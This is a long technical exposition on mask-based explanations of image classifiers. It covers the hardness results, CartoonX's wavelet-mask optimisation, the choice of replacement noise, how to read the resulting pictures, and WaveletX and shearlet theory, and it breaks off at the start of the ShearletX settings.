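They showed that deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ bits exists is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete whenever $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here even the check is hard, because it requires determining what share of all possible fillings preserves the output, and PP is the class for questions of that kind. $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ combines the two difficulties, and a complete problem is as hard as any other in its class.

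In practice, sampling can check whether a set is $\delta$-relevant. If every set is either $\delta$-relevant or falls short by at least 0.1, then 220 random fillings are enough to judge a set correctly with probability at least two thirds, and repeating the test makes it more reliable. Finding a small $\delta$-relevant set remains hard, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keeping all $d$ bits is already within a factor of $d$, so the theorem rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

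The proof turns a satisfiability problem into an explanation problem. A satisfiability problem asks whether some way of setting a formula's variables to true or false makes the formula true, and no efficient method for solving it is known. Wäldchen and colleagues build a function that outputs 1 if the formula is true when each variable is replaced by the AND of several separate bits, or if a long row of extra bits are all 1. The input to explain consists entirely of 1s, so the output is 1.

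A variable is true only if all its bits are 1, so fixing its bits makes it true and leaving them random makes it almost certainly false. Choosing which bits to fix therefore means choosing values for the formula's variables. With ten variables and $\delta = 0.9$, seven bits per variable are enough, because the chance that any variable left random is true is at most $10 \cdot 2^{-7} \approx 0.08$. If some choice satisfies the formula, fixing at most 70 bits is enough to preserve the output. If none does, only the extra row can produce a 1, and the mask has to fix nearly all of it. Wäldchen and colleagues make this row so long that even a crude estimate of the smallest set's size would be enough to distinguish the two cases, and so solve the satisfiability problem.

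The result carries over to neural networks, because a network of moderate size can compute any such function. But it concerns the worst case, and the functions in the proof are contrived. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people routinely solve problems that are hard in this sense, and a network trained on photographs may well be an easier case. In practice, a mask found by any fast method may preserve the decision very well, but nobody can say how much smaller the smallest such mask would be.

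### A mask that gradient descent can adjust

The usual way round this is to let each weight take any value between 0 and 1 and to replace the limit on their number with a penalty on their sum, called an L1 penalty:

$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^k} \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[d\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(y)\big)\Big] + \lambda \|s\|_1 .$$

Gradient descent can now lower all the weights a little at a time. A weight stays high only if lowering it would raise the distortion by at least $\lambda$ per unit of weight.

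In the toy classifier, the penalty lowers the weight of even the coefficient that alone determines the decision. Let $d$ be the squared difference in probability, set $\lambda = 0.1$, and use zeros as replacement values again. The mask should give weight 1 to the third coefficient and 0 to the others. But lowering the third weight from 1 to 0.79 reduces the penalty by 0.021 and adds only about 0.005 in distortion, so 0.79 is a better solution to the relaxed problem, with a class probability of 0.91. Heiß and colleagues did not see intermediate weights in their experiments, but the formula allows them.

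The relaxed problem also need not be convex, so it can have several local minima, and gradient descent may settle in one that is not the lowest. Kolek and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first treats each weight as the probability of keeping a part and optimises those probabilities, so that the classifier's input either includes a part or leaves it out. In practice, this again needs a smooth approximation. The second, matching pursuit, starts from an empty mask and repeatedly adds the part that lowers the distortion most. With 65,536 wavelet coefficients, choosing the first part alone would take 65,536 tests. Matching pursuit can also miss parts that lower the distortion only when kept together. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 when two bits agree, keeping either bit alone is no better than keeping neither, so the first step has no basis for choosing either bit.

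### CartoonX step by step

CartoonX solves the relaxed problem on wavelet coefficients. Kolek and colleagues ran it on ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1.

1. Apply the DWT to the red, green and blue channels, with the Daubechies 3 wavelet and five scales. Group the three colour coefficients that share a place, scale and orientation into one part $h_i$.
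2. For each scale, compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its coefficients, taking all colours together.
3. Give every part a weight of 1.
4. Draw 64 complete sets of random coefficients, each value from a Gaussian distribution with the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its scale.
5. Mix each random set with the image's own coefficients according to the weights, apply the inverse DWT and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. This produces 64 altered images.
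6. Run the classifier on all 64 and average the squared distance between its outputs and its output for the original.
7. Add $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights, compute the gradient of the total with respect to every weight, take one step with a step size of 0.001 and clip the weights to the range from 0 to 1.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until 2,000 steps are complete.
9. Compute the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale copy of the photograph, multiply them by the final weights, apply the inverse DWT and clip again. The result is the explanation.

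The steps use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. One explanation takes 128,000 runs of the classifier, and each gradient must pass back through the network and the inverse DWT. The method therefore works only for classifiers that supply gradients, although Kolek and colleagues describe it as model-agnostic.

At the start, all weights are 1 and the altered images are identical to the original. The distortion is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The first step therefore comes entirely from the penalty and lowers every weight equally. This lets noise into the images, which changes the classifier's output, and the distortion gradient starts to oppose the penalty on the weights that preserve the decision. With Adam, a weight affected only by the penalty falls by about 0.001 per step and reaches zero about halfway through the run.

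Kolek and colleagues tried four measures of distortion, including the squared difference in the predicted label's probability and a comparison of all the class probabilities, and saw no significant difference in the explanations. Different wavelets also gave consistent results, except the Haar wavelet, which produced pictures made of large squares. The transform pads the image with zeros, so it treats the area beyond the border as black. In a bright photograph, this creates a false edge at the border, which JPEG2000 avoids by mirroring the image.

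The penalty matters more. Kolek and colleagues give it as $\lambda k$, the total penalty on a mask in which all $k$ weights are 1, and choose values between 20 and 80 for CartoonX and between 3 and 20 for Pixel RDE. With $k$ at about 65,000, raising a single wavelet weight from 0 to 1 adds between 0.0003 and 0.0012 to the objective. A squared difference in probability is never more than 1, so the objective for an empty mask is at most 1. A mask that achieves a lower value than the empty mask must therefore have an average weight below 5% at $\lambda k = 20$ and below 1.25% at $\lambda k = 80$. In their paper on the general framework, Kolek and colleagues multiply the squared difference by 100 and set $\lambda$ to 3 for CartoonX and 0.6 for Pixel RDE, so the settings in the two papers are not directly comparable.

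CartoonX uses one mask for all three colour channels, which cuts the number of weights to a third but means the mask cannot separate colour from shape. If a classifier recognises a fire engine by its red surface, CartoonX can keep or drop the surface's coefficients in all three channels, but it cannot keep only those in the red channel.

The greyscale display makes this harder to see. Hege and colleagues say they chose grey to make the explanation easy to tell from the photograph. But the optimisation runs the classifier on colour images with noise in place of the discarded coefficients, while the published picture is grey and has nothing in their place. Kolek and colleagues describe this picture as enough to retain the decision, yet the algorithm never runs the classifier on it. If a class depends on colour, the classifier could keep its decision through all 2,000 optimisation steps and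 still change it when given the grey picture.

### What to put in the gaps

Every RDE depends on its perturbation distribution, which Kolek and colleagues call the obfuscation strategy. Suppose the toy classifier's four coefficients belong to one scale. Their mean is 4.375 and their standard deviation is about 3.9, so the noise in CartoonX would come from a Gaussian distribution with those values. The toy classifier favours the class whenever the third coefficient is above 0.5, as about 84% of the random values are. An empty mask has a distortion of about 0.15 with this noise, compared with 0.93 when zeros replace the missing coefficients. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, the mask for the same image and classifier keeps the third coefficient if the replacements are zeros and keeps nothing if they are noise.

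Kolek and colleagues compared noise with zeros on real photographs and found the explanations from noise much more meaningful. They judged this by eye, and an explanation that looks more meaningful may not be more accurate.

Matching the mean and spread of each scale does not make the altered images realistic. For example, a scale might have 100 coefficients, of which 99 are zero and one, on an edge, is 10. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation gives coefficients mostly between $-2$ and $2$. The total energy is about right, but a faint texture across the whole image has replaced the sharp edge. In real images, large coefficients also lie next to each other along a line, whereas the noise is independent from place to place. The classifier was not trained on such altered images, so its output on them may reflect how the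 network happens to extrapolate.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, drew the opposite conclusion to Kolek's group and filled the gaps with a generative model. Their network, trained to complete pictures, uses the remaining pixels to generate plausible content for the holes. This tests what the classifier would decide if the missing region had contained something else realistic. The generated fills led to masks with fewer stray marks than average colours, blur or noise did. On 1,971 ImageNet images, the strongest generator left the smallest share of the mask outside the human-drawn box around the object. But this measure assumes that a classifier should rely on the object itself, so including the spoon in a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" would count as an error. Chang and colleagues also saw more artifacts when they tried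 to destroy a class than when they tried to preserve it. They suspected that lowering one class is easy because raising any of the other 999 will do, which is an argument for the preservation game that RDE is based on.

Kolek and colleagues decided against using an inpainting network for CartoonX, although three of them had used one in the work on instruments. If the mask leaves out a region, the region may be unimportant, or the inpainting network may have been able to reconstruct it from the rest of the image. Their example is an inpainting network that paints a car wherever there is a traffic light. A mask could then keep only the traffic light and the classifier would still predict "car", so the explanation would describe the behaviour of the inpainting network. They preferred simple noise whose behaviour they understood, and accepted that it does not represent real images.

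Later work has not settled the dispute. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for inpainting because masking and blurring produce images unlike any natural example.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also recommends staying close to the training data, but adds that the generator is another model that needs validation. One way to check it is to try a different generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how people and AI models describe scenes after an object is removed. Its main experiments use one inpainting model, and the main finding held in a repeat on 1,306 altered scenes with a very different model. A comparable test for CartoonX would repeat the search with several kinds of replacement and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

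Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured this trade-off by scoring common replacements on how much information they remove and how far they push images from those the network was trained on. None did well on both counts, and inpainting did not solve the problem. They also showed the classifier images containing only the replacement, and for most kinds of replacement it assigned a class with high confidence. This is a danger for a sparse mask, which leaves the classifier with an image made mostly of replacement values. If those values alone lead to the right class, a nearly empty mask will pass the test.

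### What "sufficient" does not mean

A low distortion shows only that, for one choice of replacement values, the retained coefficients are enough to keep the classifier's output roughly constant on average.

The kept coefficients may not be necessary for the decision, just as a mask that keeps one of two dogs does not show that the label depends on that dog. Kolek and colleagues conclude from one CartoonX picture that a snail's shell is enough for the label "snail", which is the kind of conclusion the method supports. They also conclude from another picture that a duck's head is not relevant, but this does not follow, because the head might have supported the label just as well with slightly more coefficients. Testing whether the classification depends on the head would require removing the head and leaving the rest of the image in place.

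The explanation need not be unique either. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, and both are 1 in the input. Keeping either bit guarantees the output, and which one the search returns may depend on the starting weights or the random draws. If coin flips replace the bits that are not kept, the empty mask preserves the output three times out of four, so it meets a threshold of $\delta = 0.75$.

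A sufficient set also doesn't reveal what caused the original decision. Experiments that change the input show how the network responds to the altered images. When it classified the original photograph, the network had every coefficient available and may have relied on a different combination. Finding out which combination it used would require examining its internal computations.

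## Why edges and smooth regions survive, and how to read the result

CartoonX applies the same sparsity penalty to every wavelet weight, regardless of the coefficient's size or how much of the image it covers. With five scales, one coarse-scale coefficient sets the average brightness of a block of about 32 by 32 pixels, while one fine-scale coefficient adjusts a block of about 2 by 2. Keeping a smooth area therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than keeping fine detail across an area of the same size.

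### The price of an edge

Suppose a 64 by 64 pixel area is bright on the left and dark on the right, with a sharp vertical edge between them. In the Haar transform, four approximation coefficients give the average brightness of the area's four blocks. The edge can need another 62 coefficients: 32 at the finest scale, then 16, 8, 4 and 2 at the coarser ones. At $\lambda k = 40$, each coefficient kept at full weight adds about 0.0006 to the objective. Keeping only the four approximation coefficients therefore adds 0.0024, while keeping all 66 to preserve the sharp edge adds 0.040.

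The mask can also blur the edge instead of removing it. Dropping the 32 finest-scale coefficients reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.0195, nearly half the total. If the output has not yet changed, this lowers the objective unless it shifts the class probability by more than about 0.14, the square root of 0.0195. A crisp edge in the final picture therefore made a noticeable difference to the classifier. If the edge is blurred, its fine detail may still have affected the output, but too little to outweigh the penalty for keeping it.

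The replacement noise also favours coarse coefficients. Replacing a coarse coefficient with noise makes a whole block of the image lighter or darker, while replacing a fine-scale one disturbs only a few pixels. Keeping just one coarse coefficient therefore avoids a large disturbance, even where the block's true brightness has nothing to do with the class.

### Reading rules

Kolek and colleagues derive two rules from these prices. Fine details that appear in a CartoonX picture are important for the classifier's output, and fine details that have given way to smooth areas are not. (They write "high-scale" for both the cheap and the expensive coefficients, but their own diagram of the transform makes clear that the expensive ones are fine-scale.)

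The first rule is sound if the search has had time to remove weights that nothing supports. The second is too strong, because blur shows only that the classifier could do without the detail at this setting of $\lambda$ and with everything else in the picture still there. The classifier may still have used the detail in the original photograph.

Neither rule covers the smooth areas that remain, which are the hardest part to interpret. A grey patch may be evidence for the class, or it may have survived because keeping it added almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. In their later ShearletX work, Kolek and colleagues concede that CartoonX's blurry areas can be quite difficult to interpret, and add a penalty on brightness to remove them.

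Black areas can also mislead. For example, the block with 8s on the left and 2s on the right has an average of 5 and a horizontal detail of 3. If the mask keeps the detail and drops the average, the inverse transform gives 3 on the left and −3 on the right, and clipping turns the −3 into 0. The picture then shows a dim strip on black where the photograph had a bright surface next to a darker one. During the search, however, the classifier received the same edge on a background of random brightness.

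The picture's brightness comes from the photograph and does not measure importance. A white shirt comes out brighter than a black one even if both have full weight. Kolek and colleagues say that readers should treat CartoonX as an image that is sufficient to retain the classifier's decision, not as a heatmap, a pixel mask or a ranking of pixels.

CartoonX is a saliency map in the broad sense that it marks what mattered to the classifier, but not in the narrower sense of a picture that scores every pixel. The group behind CartoonX used the broad sense a year later, when it listed wavelet masks among saliency map methods. The common description of CartoonX as a "sharper" saliency map can mislead, because a crisp line in the picture means that the classifier needed a crisp line there, not that the method has located the evidence more precisely than a heat map would.

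### The published cases

Two photographs in the CartoonX paper illustrate the rules. In one, a classifier recognises a sports car in a scene with an SUV and some dogs, and CartoonX blurs the SUV and the dogs. In the other, labelled "basketball", CartoonX keeps the player and the basket and blurs the crowd. Kolek and colleagues conclude that the dogs, the SUV and the crowd are irrelevant.

The pictures support only the narrower claim that the classifier does not need detail in those objects to assign its labels. A blurred crowd still gives the background a certain brightness, and it may still help suggest a sports hall. Kolek and colleagues also call CartoonX class-discriminative, because the blurred objects in the first photograph belong to other classes. A direct test would be to rerun the search on the same photograph, this time preserving the probability of a dog breed, and check whether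 the dogs become sharp and the car blurs.

The better-known cases are mistakes by MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network that gets about 68% of ImageNet photographs right.

A network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog "diaper". In the CartoonX picture, Kolek and colleagues see the man holding a baby. They suggest that the network "possibly" associates diapers with babies, and babies with the way the man is holding the dog. The picture shows that the network can still produce the label without the details that make the dog look like a dog. The resemblance to a baby is a human judgement, made by people who already knew the label. Both associations are guesses, which an experimenter could test by putting a rolled-up blanket in the man's arms, or by changing his pose and leaving the dog alone. Fong and Vedaldi ran this kind of test for the label "chocolate sauce" by blurring the spoon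 and the jar in turn.

The classifier labeled another photograph, of a dog on a leopard-print chair, "Egyptian cat". In the CartoonX picture, the dog's head joins parts of the armchair that look like a cat's torso and legs. Kolek and colleagues say that the picture reveals the cat, but they also mention that Egyptian cats can have leopard-like markings, so the upholstery alone may have produced the label. Photographing the dog on a plain chair of the same shape would help to distinguish between these explanations.

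The cat may also be an explanation artifact. A wavelet mask can only weaken coefficients that the photograph already has, but it can still create a new figure by removing edges. If it removes the boundary between the dog and the chair, the two merge into one outline. Unlike the artificial barn, which came from added edges, the cat would then come from removed ones, so a count of added edges would not detect it. The network did label the original photograph an Egyptian cat, which needs some explanation, but the merged outline may be sufficient for that label without having caused it.

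The most convincing case is a man in a striped sweater, seen from behind, whom the network labelled "screw". CartoonX keeps the stripes, and Kolek and colleagues attribute the label to their resemblance to a screw. Stripes have many edges, which take many wavelet coefficients to keep, so by the first rule they mattered. Kolek and colleagues' explanation adds little beyond the resemblance to a screw thread, and anyone could test it by editing the stripes out.

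MobileNetV3-Small mislabels almost a third of ImageNet photographs, so three striking mistakes picked from thousands are weak evidence about the typical case. Kolek and colleagues also show randomly chosen photographs, for which they call the explanations consistently interpretable, and a set of failures in which they could not make sense of the explanation. For most of these failures, the other explanation methods did not give interpretable results either. They add that the network may have based its decisions on features that people cannot interpret.

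The CIFAR-10 classifiers that stayed confident on meaningless fragments suggest that this is possible. But if a readable picture counts as a success for CartoonX and an unreadable one counts against the network, no picture can count against CartoonX. Researchers could show people the pictures without the labels and ask what they see. If most of them saw a cat on the chair, the reading would at least not depend on knowing the answer.

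### Does the wavelet basis draw the cartoon?

The cartoon look comes from the wavelets and would appear whatever the classifier did, which is the main objection to these explanations. Keeping a photograph's largest wavelet coefficients also gives edges and smooth areas, with no classifier involved. Kolek and colleagues chose wavelets partly for this look, so it can't count as a finding about the network. It remains open whether the classifier affects which edges survive and where.

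The clearest evidence for the objection is that switching to the Haar wavelet makes the explanation blocky, even though the photograph and the network stay the same. The blocks come from the wavelet, and the smooth shading in the other explanations may likewise come from their wavelets. The explanations made with smoother wavelets agree on some things, such as which object stays in focus. These are more likely to reflect the classifier, although similar wavelets could also share a bias.

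*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which gives wavelet coefficients importance scores. According to the paper, the Haar wavelet brings out sudden transitions, Daubechies wavelets bring out smooth patterns and fine texture, and the CDF family brings out curves and contours. Only the importance of a given scale at a given location is independent of the choice of wavelet. Texture in one picture and contours in another may therefore reflect the same sensitivity, shown with different wavelets.

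Kolek and colleagues also found that CartoonX pictures change less than those of Pixel RDE as $\lambda$ rises. They consider this stability a practical advantage because it helps users find a suitable $\lambda$ faster. But the stability can also be explained by how they display the two methods. Pixel RDE's picture is the mask itself, which is yellow all over at $\lambda = 0$ because every weight is still 1. CartoonX's picture is the masked photograph, which at $\lambda = 0$ is the ordinary grey photograph. If the weight on a coefficient close to zero falls from 1 to 0, the CartoonX picture hardly changes. Most coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, so thousands of weights could change without a visible effect. Comparing the two lists of weights would be fairer than comparing the pictures.

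The agreement between the four distortion measures is little evidence either way. When the network is almost certain of a label, preserving that label's probability also keeps all the others near zero, so the four measures impose nearly the same requirement. Changing the replacement values from noise to zeros does alter the pictures, so they depend on more than the photograph and the basis. This shows that the pictures depend on the replacement values, but it doesn't show that they depend on what the network has learned.

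The blurred crowd is better evidence against the objection. A crowd has many strong edges, and a rule that kept the largest coefficients would probably keep many of them. CartoonX dropped them and kept the player's, so the network's output probably influenced which edges it kept. Still, this is one photograph that Kolek and colleagues chose as an illustration.

### A control with random weights

A more systematic test would replace the network's learned weights with random ones and repeat the search on the same photographs. If the explanations stayed much the same, they would reflect the photograph, the basis and the noise rather than the learned weights.

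The CartoonX paper has no such control, and neither of the two teams that have since tried to reproduce its results lists one among the claims it set out to check. Patra, Taslimi and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility Study of "CartoonX"*, examined the method, its piecewise smooth pictures and its lower distortion. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX* confirms that the explanations are piecewise smooth and finds that most of them give valuable insights. However, the basis would produce piecewise smooth explanations with any network. The same study also replaced the convolutional network with a Vision Transformer, which has a very different architecture, and the explanations were almost as good. This may mean that CartoonX works for many kinds of network, or that much of the picture does not depend on the network. Testing a network with random weights would help to decide between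 the two.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports this control for SEAMS, another method that searches for a sufficient mask and whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the masks for the trained network and a fully randomised one correlated at only 0.278. After a cut-off at 0.5, the overlap between the two masks was about 4% of their combined area. SEAMS masks clearly depend on the learned weights, although the positive correlation suggests that some of their structure comes from the photograph or the method.

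CartoonX would need a more careful version of this test. An untrained network may give each of the 1,000 classes a probability near 0.001, whatever the image. If noise changes that probability by another 0.001, the squared difference is one millionth, far smaller than the penalty on a single mask weight. The optimization would then set every weight to zero and produce a black picture. CartoonX would pass the test trivially, because a black picture looks nothing like the original explanation. To avoid this, an experimenter could adjust $\lambda$ until the masks for the trained and untrained networks keep the same number of coefficients, and then compare which ones they keep. It would also be useful to compare both sets with the same number of the image's largest coefficients, which can be selected without a network.

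Even then, some preference for coarse scales would probably remain. Kasmi and colleagues ran a randomisation test on WAM and note that untrained networks also favour coarse scales over fine ones.

### Texture and the minimal images

CartoonX's sparsity penalty makes it hard to show that a network relies on texture. A 64 by 64 pixel area has 4,096 coefficients, and in a texture such as fur or gravel nearly all of them are non-zero. At $\lambda k = 40$, a mask that keeps more than about 1,640 coefficients at full weight scores worse than an empty one. The best mask therefore cannot keep the whole area intact, even if the classifier depends on it entirely. It could keep a small sample of the texture, or only its coarser scales, if that were enough for the label.

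The noise may also hide a reliance on texture, because it supplies roughly the right amount of fine-scale variation. A network that recognises gravel mainly by its roughness might classify the noise as gravel. The mask could then drop the real texture without hurting the classification, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network did not rely on texture.

Kasmi and colleagues found plenty of texture with a related method. They start with a mask that keeps every wavelet coefficient and adjust it by gradient descent, setting the coefficients it removes to zero. In the results, which they call minimal images, up to 90% of the coefficients are zero and the class score is at least as high as before. They ran the search on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for 500 steps each, with a range of penalties. As the penalty rises, the background disappears first, then the colours and finally the object's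 shape. They take the remaining texture as support for an earlier finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

The objective that they print does not match this description:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^k} \; f_c\big(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z \odot m)\big) + \alpha \|m\|_1 .$$

Here $z$ holds the wavelet coefficients, $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, $\alpha$ is the penalty weight and $f_c$ is the class score. The method's project page, *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method*, gives the same formula and defines $f_c$ as the logit, the score before the softmax. Minimising this formula lowers the class score instead of preserving it. The formula combines the score term of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game with the mask penalty of their preservation game.

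The sign of $f_c$ determines which coefficients the mask keeps. Suppose that keeping one coefficient raises the class score by 5, keeping another lowers it by 3, and $\alpha = 1$. The printed objective is then $6m_1 - 2m_2$ plus a constant, and its minimum keeps only the second coefficient, which lowers the score. With a minus sign in front of $f_c$, the objective becomes $-4m_1 + 4m_2$ plus a constant, and its minimum keeps only the first. Since the reported class scores stay high, Kasmi and colleagues probably ran the version with the minus sign and misprinted the formula. But their update rule for the mask contains the same error, so nobody could reproduce the images from the printed equations.

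Even with the sign corrected, the 90% figure is less striking than it sounds. Mallat removed almost 94% of a photograph's coefficients by size alone, with a squared error of only 0.5%. A classifier would probably still recognise many photographs after that, so the figure gives limited support to Kasmi and colleagues' suggestion that the decision may rely on a minimal subset of coefficients. A search that rewards a higher score can also favour coefficients that make the image more typical of its class than it was, instead of just preserving the original decision.

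The texture in the minimal images is consistent with its scarcity in CartoonX. A minimal image can keep 10% of its coefficients, while CartoonX's usual penalties allow an average weight of at most 5%, and often much less. The two methods also replace removed coefficients with different values, and the zeros used in the minimal images cannot imitate a texture such as gravel. Kasmi and colleagues propose repeating their search on networks trained to rely on shape. If texture survived there too, it would probably come from the method and not from the network.

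## Removing blur and following edges: WaveletX and ShearletX

In the ShearletX paper, Kolek and colleagues criticise their earlier method, CartoonX, for leaving blurred areas whose meaning is unclear. They also point out that they had never compared it with smooth pixel masks, which produce smooth pictures too, so they had shown no clear advantage over them. WaveletX deals with the blur by adding one penalty to CartoonX. ShearletX keeps that penalty but replaces the wavelets with shearlets, aiming to separate overlapping fine patterns, which a smooth pixel mask cannot do.

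### A price on brightness

WaveletX looks for the mask $m$ that solves

$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\Phi_c\big(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(m \odot \mathcal{W}x + (1-m)\odot u)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 - \lambda_2 \big\|\mathcal{W}^{-1}(m \odot \mathcal{W}x)\big\|_1 .$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ is the DWT, $u$ holds the random replacement coefficients and $\Phi_c$ is the probability of the class. The first term is the average class probability when noise replaces what the mask removes. The second is the familiar penalty on the sum of the mask's weights. The third term is new, and sums the absolute pixel values of the explanation without any noise added.

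Kolek and colleagues equate the objective at $\lambda_2 = 0$ with that of CartoonX. The two differ slightly, because RDE penalises any change in the classifier's output, while this objective rewards every rise in the class probability. The difference hardly matters for a label with a probability of 0.99. If the probability is 0.3, however, WaveletX can improve its objective by raising it to 0.9, and the picture then shows a more typical member of the class than the photograph did.

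For example, one coarse-scale coefficient is enough to describe a smooth grey area of 32 by 32 pixels with brightness 0.5. The area therefore adds 1 to the sum of the weights, but it adds $1{,}024 \times 0.5 = 512$ to the sum of the pixel values. Kolek and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$ for WaveletX, so the new penalty on the pixel values is 5,120, while the penalty on the coefficient's weight is 1.

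Taken literally, these settings would leave almost nothing in the picture, because the penalty for fully keeping a single coefficient would cancel out even a class probability of 1. The code presumably divides each sum by its number of terms. If so, keeping the grey area in a 256 by 256 image adds a penalty of 0.000015 for the coefficient and 0.078 for the brightness. The area stays in the picture only if it raises the class probability by about 0.08.

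The penalty also treats an edge differently from the surface around it. Take two neighbouring pixels of brightness 8 and 2, with an average of 5 and a detail of 3:

| Kept | Resulting pixels | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Average and detail | 8, 2 | 10 |
| Average only | 5, 5 | 10 |
| Detail only | 3, −3 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0 |

Blurring the edge does not reduce the spatial penalty, but removing the average while keeping the edge does. The same is true for any two pixels, because brightness is never negative and so the detail cannot exceed the average. WaveletX images therefore tend to show bright lines on black.

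This closes a gap in the reading rules for CartoonX, which gave no guidance on the smooth areas that remain. Kolek and colleagues state that a smooth area now remains only if it is important to the classifier, citing the head of an English foxhound and the skin of a frog. That is reasonable for bright areas, but the penalty is proportional to brightness, with black counted as zero. A white surface therefore has to contribute twice as much as a mid-grey one to remain, while a black cat's flank incurs almost no penalty. In the finished picture, a reader could not tell the flank from an area that the mask had removed.

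Kolek and colleagues made the CartoonX examples in the paper's comparison pictures by running WaveletX with $\lambda_2 = 0$ and leaving its other settings unchanged, including 300 optimisation steps instead of CartoonX's original 2,000. If the code does average the weights, the penalty for keeping every coefficient is 1, compared with 20 to 80 in the original CartoonX experiments. A lighter penalty leaves more in the picture, so the comparison may overstate how much blur CartoonX produces at its intended settings.

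### Why square wavelets waste coefficients

Removing blur does not reduce the number of wavelets needed to represent an edge. Following an object's outline at a width of one pixel still takes about one small square wavelet per pixel of length. Far fewer long, thin pieces would cover the same outline, though each can extend only until the curve bends out of it.

By Taylor's theorem, the gap between a smooth curve and its tangent grows in proportion to the square of the distance from the point where they touch. Take an image of width 1 that is 256 pixels across, and a curve that bends like a circle of radius 1. After a distance of 1/16, or 16 pixels, the gap is about $(1/16)^2/2 = 1/512$, which is half a pixel, so a piece 16 pixels long and one pixel wide still fits the curve. Covering an outline of length 1 takes 16 such pieces, compared with 256 one-pixel squares. Kutyniok and colleagues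 use the same expansion to derive the general rule that the best width for a piece is about the square of its length.

The system also needs a way to turn the stretched wavelets. If they all point the same way, they fit the outline only where it runs in that direction.

### Building a shearlet

A shearlet system starts from one function, the mother shearlet $\psi$, which oscillates from left to right. Three operations produce all the others. Translation moves the function to a place $t$. Anisotropic scaling shrinks it by different amounts in the two directions, and shearing slants it:

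$$A_a = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & \sqrt{a} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Together they give

$$\psi_{a,s,t}(x) = a^{-3/4}\, \psi\big(A_a^{-1} S_s^{-1}(x-t)\big).$$

With $a = 1/256$, a mother shearlet of width and height 1 becomes an upright needle 1/256 wide and 1/16 long, the shape in the example above. The shear moves the point $(0,1)$ to $(s,1)$, so $s = 0$ leaves the needle upright and $s = 1$ tilts it by 45 degrees. The factor $a^{-3/4}$ keeps the function's $L^2$ norm at 1. A shearlet coefficient is the inner product of the image with one of these needles, and it is large when an edge runs along the needle.

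A drawback of shearing compared with rotation is that $s$ must grow without limit as the needle gets closer to flat. A second family, with the two coordinates swapped, covers the flatter directions, so $s$ can stay between about −1 and 1 in both families. In the discrete systems that Kutyniok and colleagues describe, the number of directions roughly doubles each time the needles become four times thinner.

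Lines leaning left and lines leaning right give a wavelet's diagonal coefficient the same size but opposite signs, so its size can't distinguish them. Shearlets have a separate coefficient for each direction, which matters when lines cross.

### The approximation rate

The count for a disc on a plain background shows the gain. Consider needles of length $2^{-k}$ and width $2^{-2k}$. About $2^k$ of them fit end to end along the outline. Each covers an area of $2^{-3k}$, and a function of length 1 on that area has height $2^{3k/2}$, so its coefficient is about $2^{-3k/2}$ in size. Keeping the needles down to this scale takes $N \approx 2 \cdot 2^k$ coefficients. The finer ones that remain contribute a squared error of about

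$$\sum_{i>k} 2^i \cdot \big(2^{-3i/2}\big)^2 = \sum_{i>k} 2^{-2i},$$

which is proportional to $2^{-2k}$ and therefore to $N^{-2}$. The corresponding sum for wavelets gave $N^{-1}$.

This sketch counts only needles that lie along the outline. A full proof must also deal with those that cross it at an angle, and the result is slightly weaker:

$$\|f - f_N\|^2 \le C\, N^{-2} (\log N)^3 .$$

*Compactly Supported Shearlets are Optimally Sparse* (2010) establishes this rate for shearlets that are zero outside a bounded area by keeping the $N$ largest coefficients. In a redundant system, this does not always give the best choice of $N$ functions. *Dualizable Shearlet Frames and Sparse Approximation* (2014) improved the exponent of the logarithm.

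The $N^{-2}$ limit for any system assumes that the search for each next function goes only a reasonable distance down a fixed list. Without this condition, the list could contain a close copy of every possible image, and one term would always be enough. According to *Generalized sampling reconstruction from Fourier measurements using compactly supported shearlets* (2015), some cartoon-like images attain the slower wavelet rate exactly, so a better proof could not give a faster rate for all such images.

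The logarithmic factor removes much of the gain at realistic numbers of terms. For $N = 1{,}000$, $(\log N)^3$ is about 330, so if the constants were equal, the shearlet bound would be only three times smaller than the wavelet rate, compared with a thousand times smaller without the factor. At a million terms it would be nearly 400 times smaller. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect sharper edges from shearlets, but it does not predict how much sharper they will be in a 256-by-256-pixel photograph.

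### ShearletX and its settings

ShearletX has the same objective as WaveletX, with the digital shearlet transform in place of the DWT:

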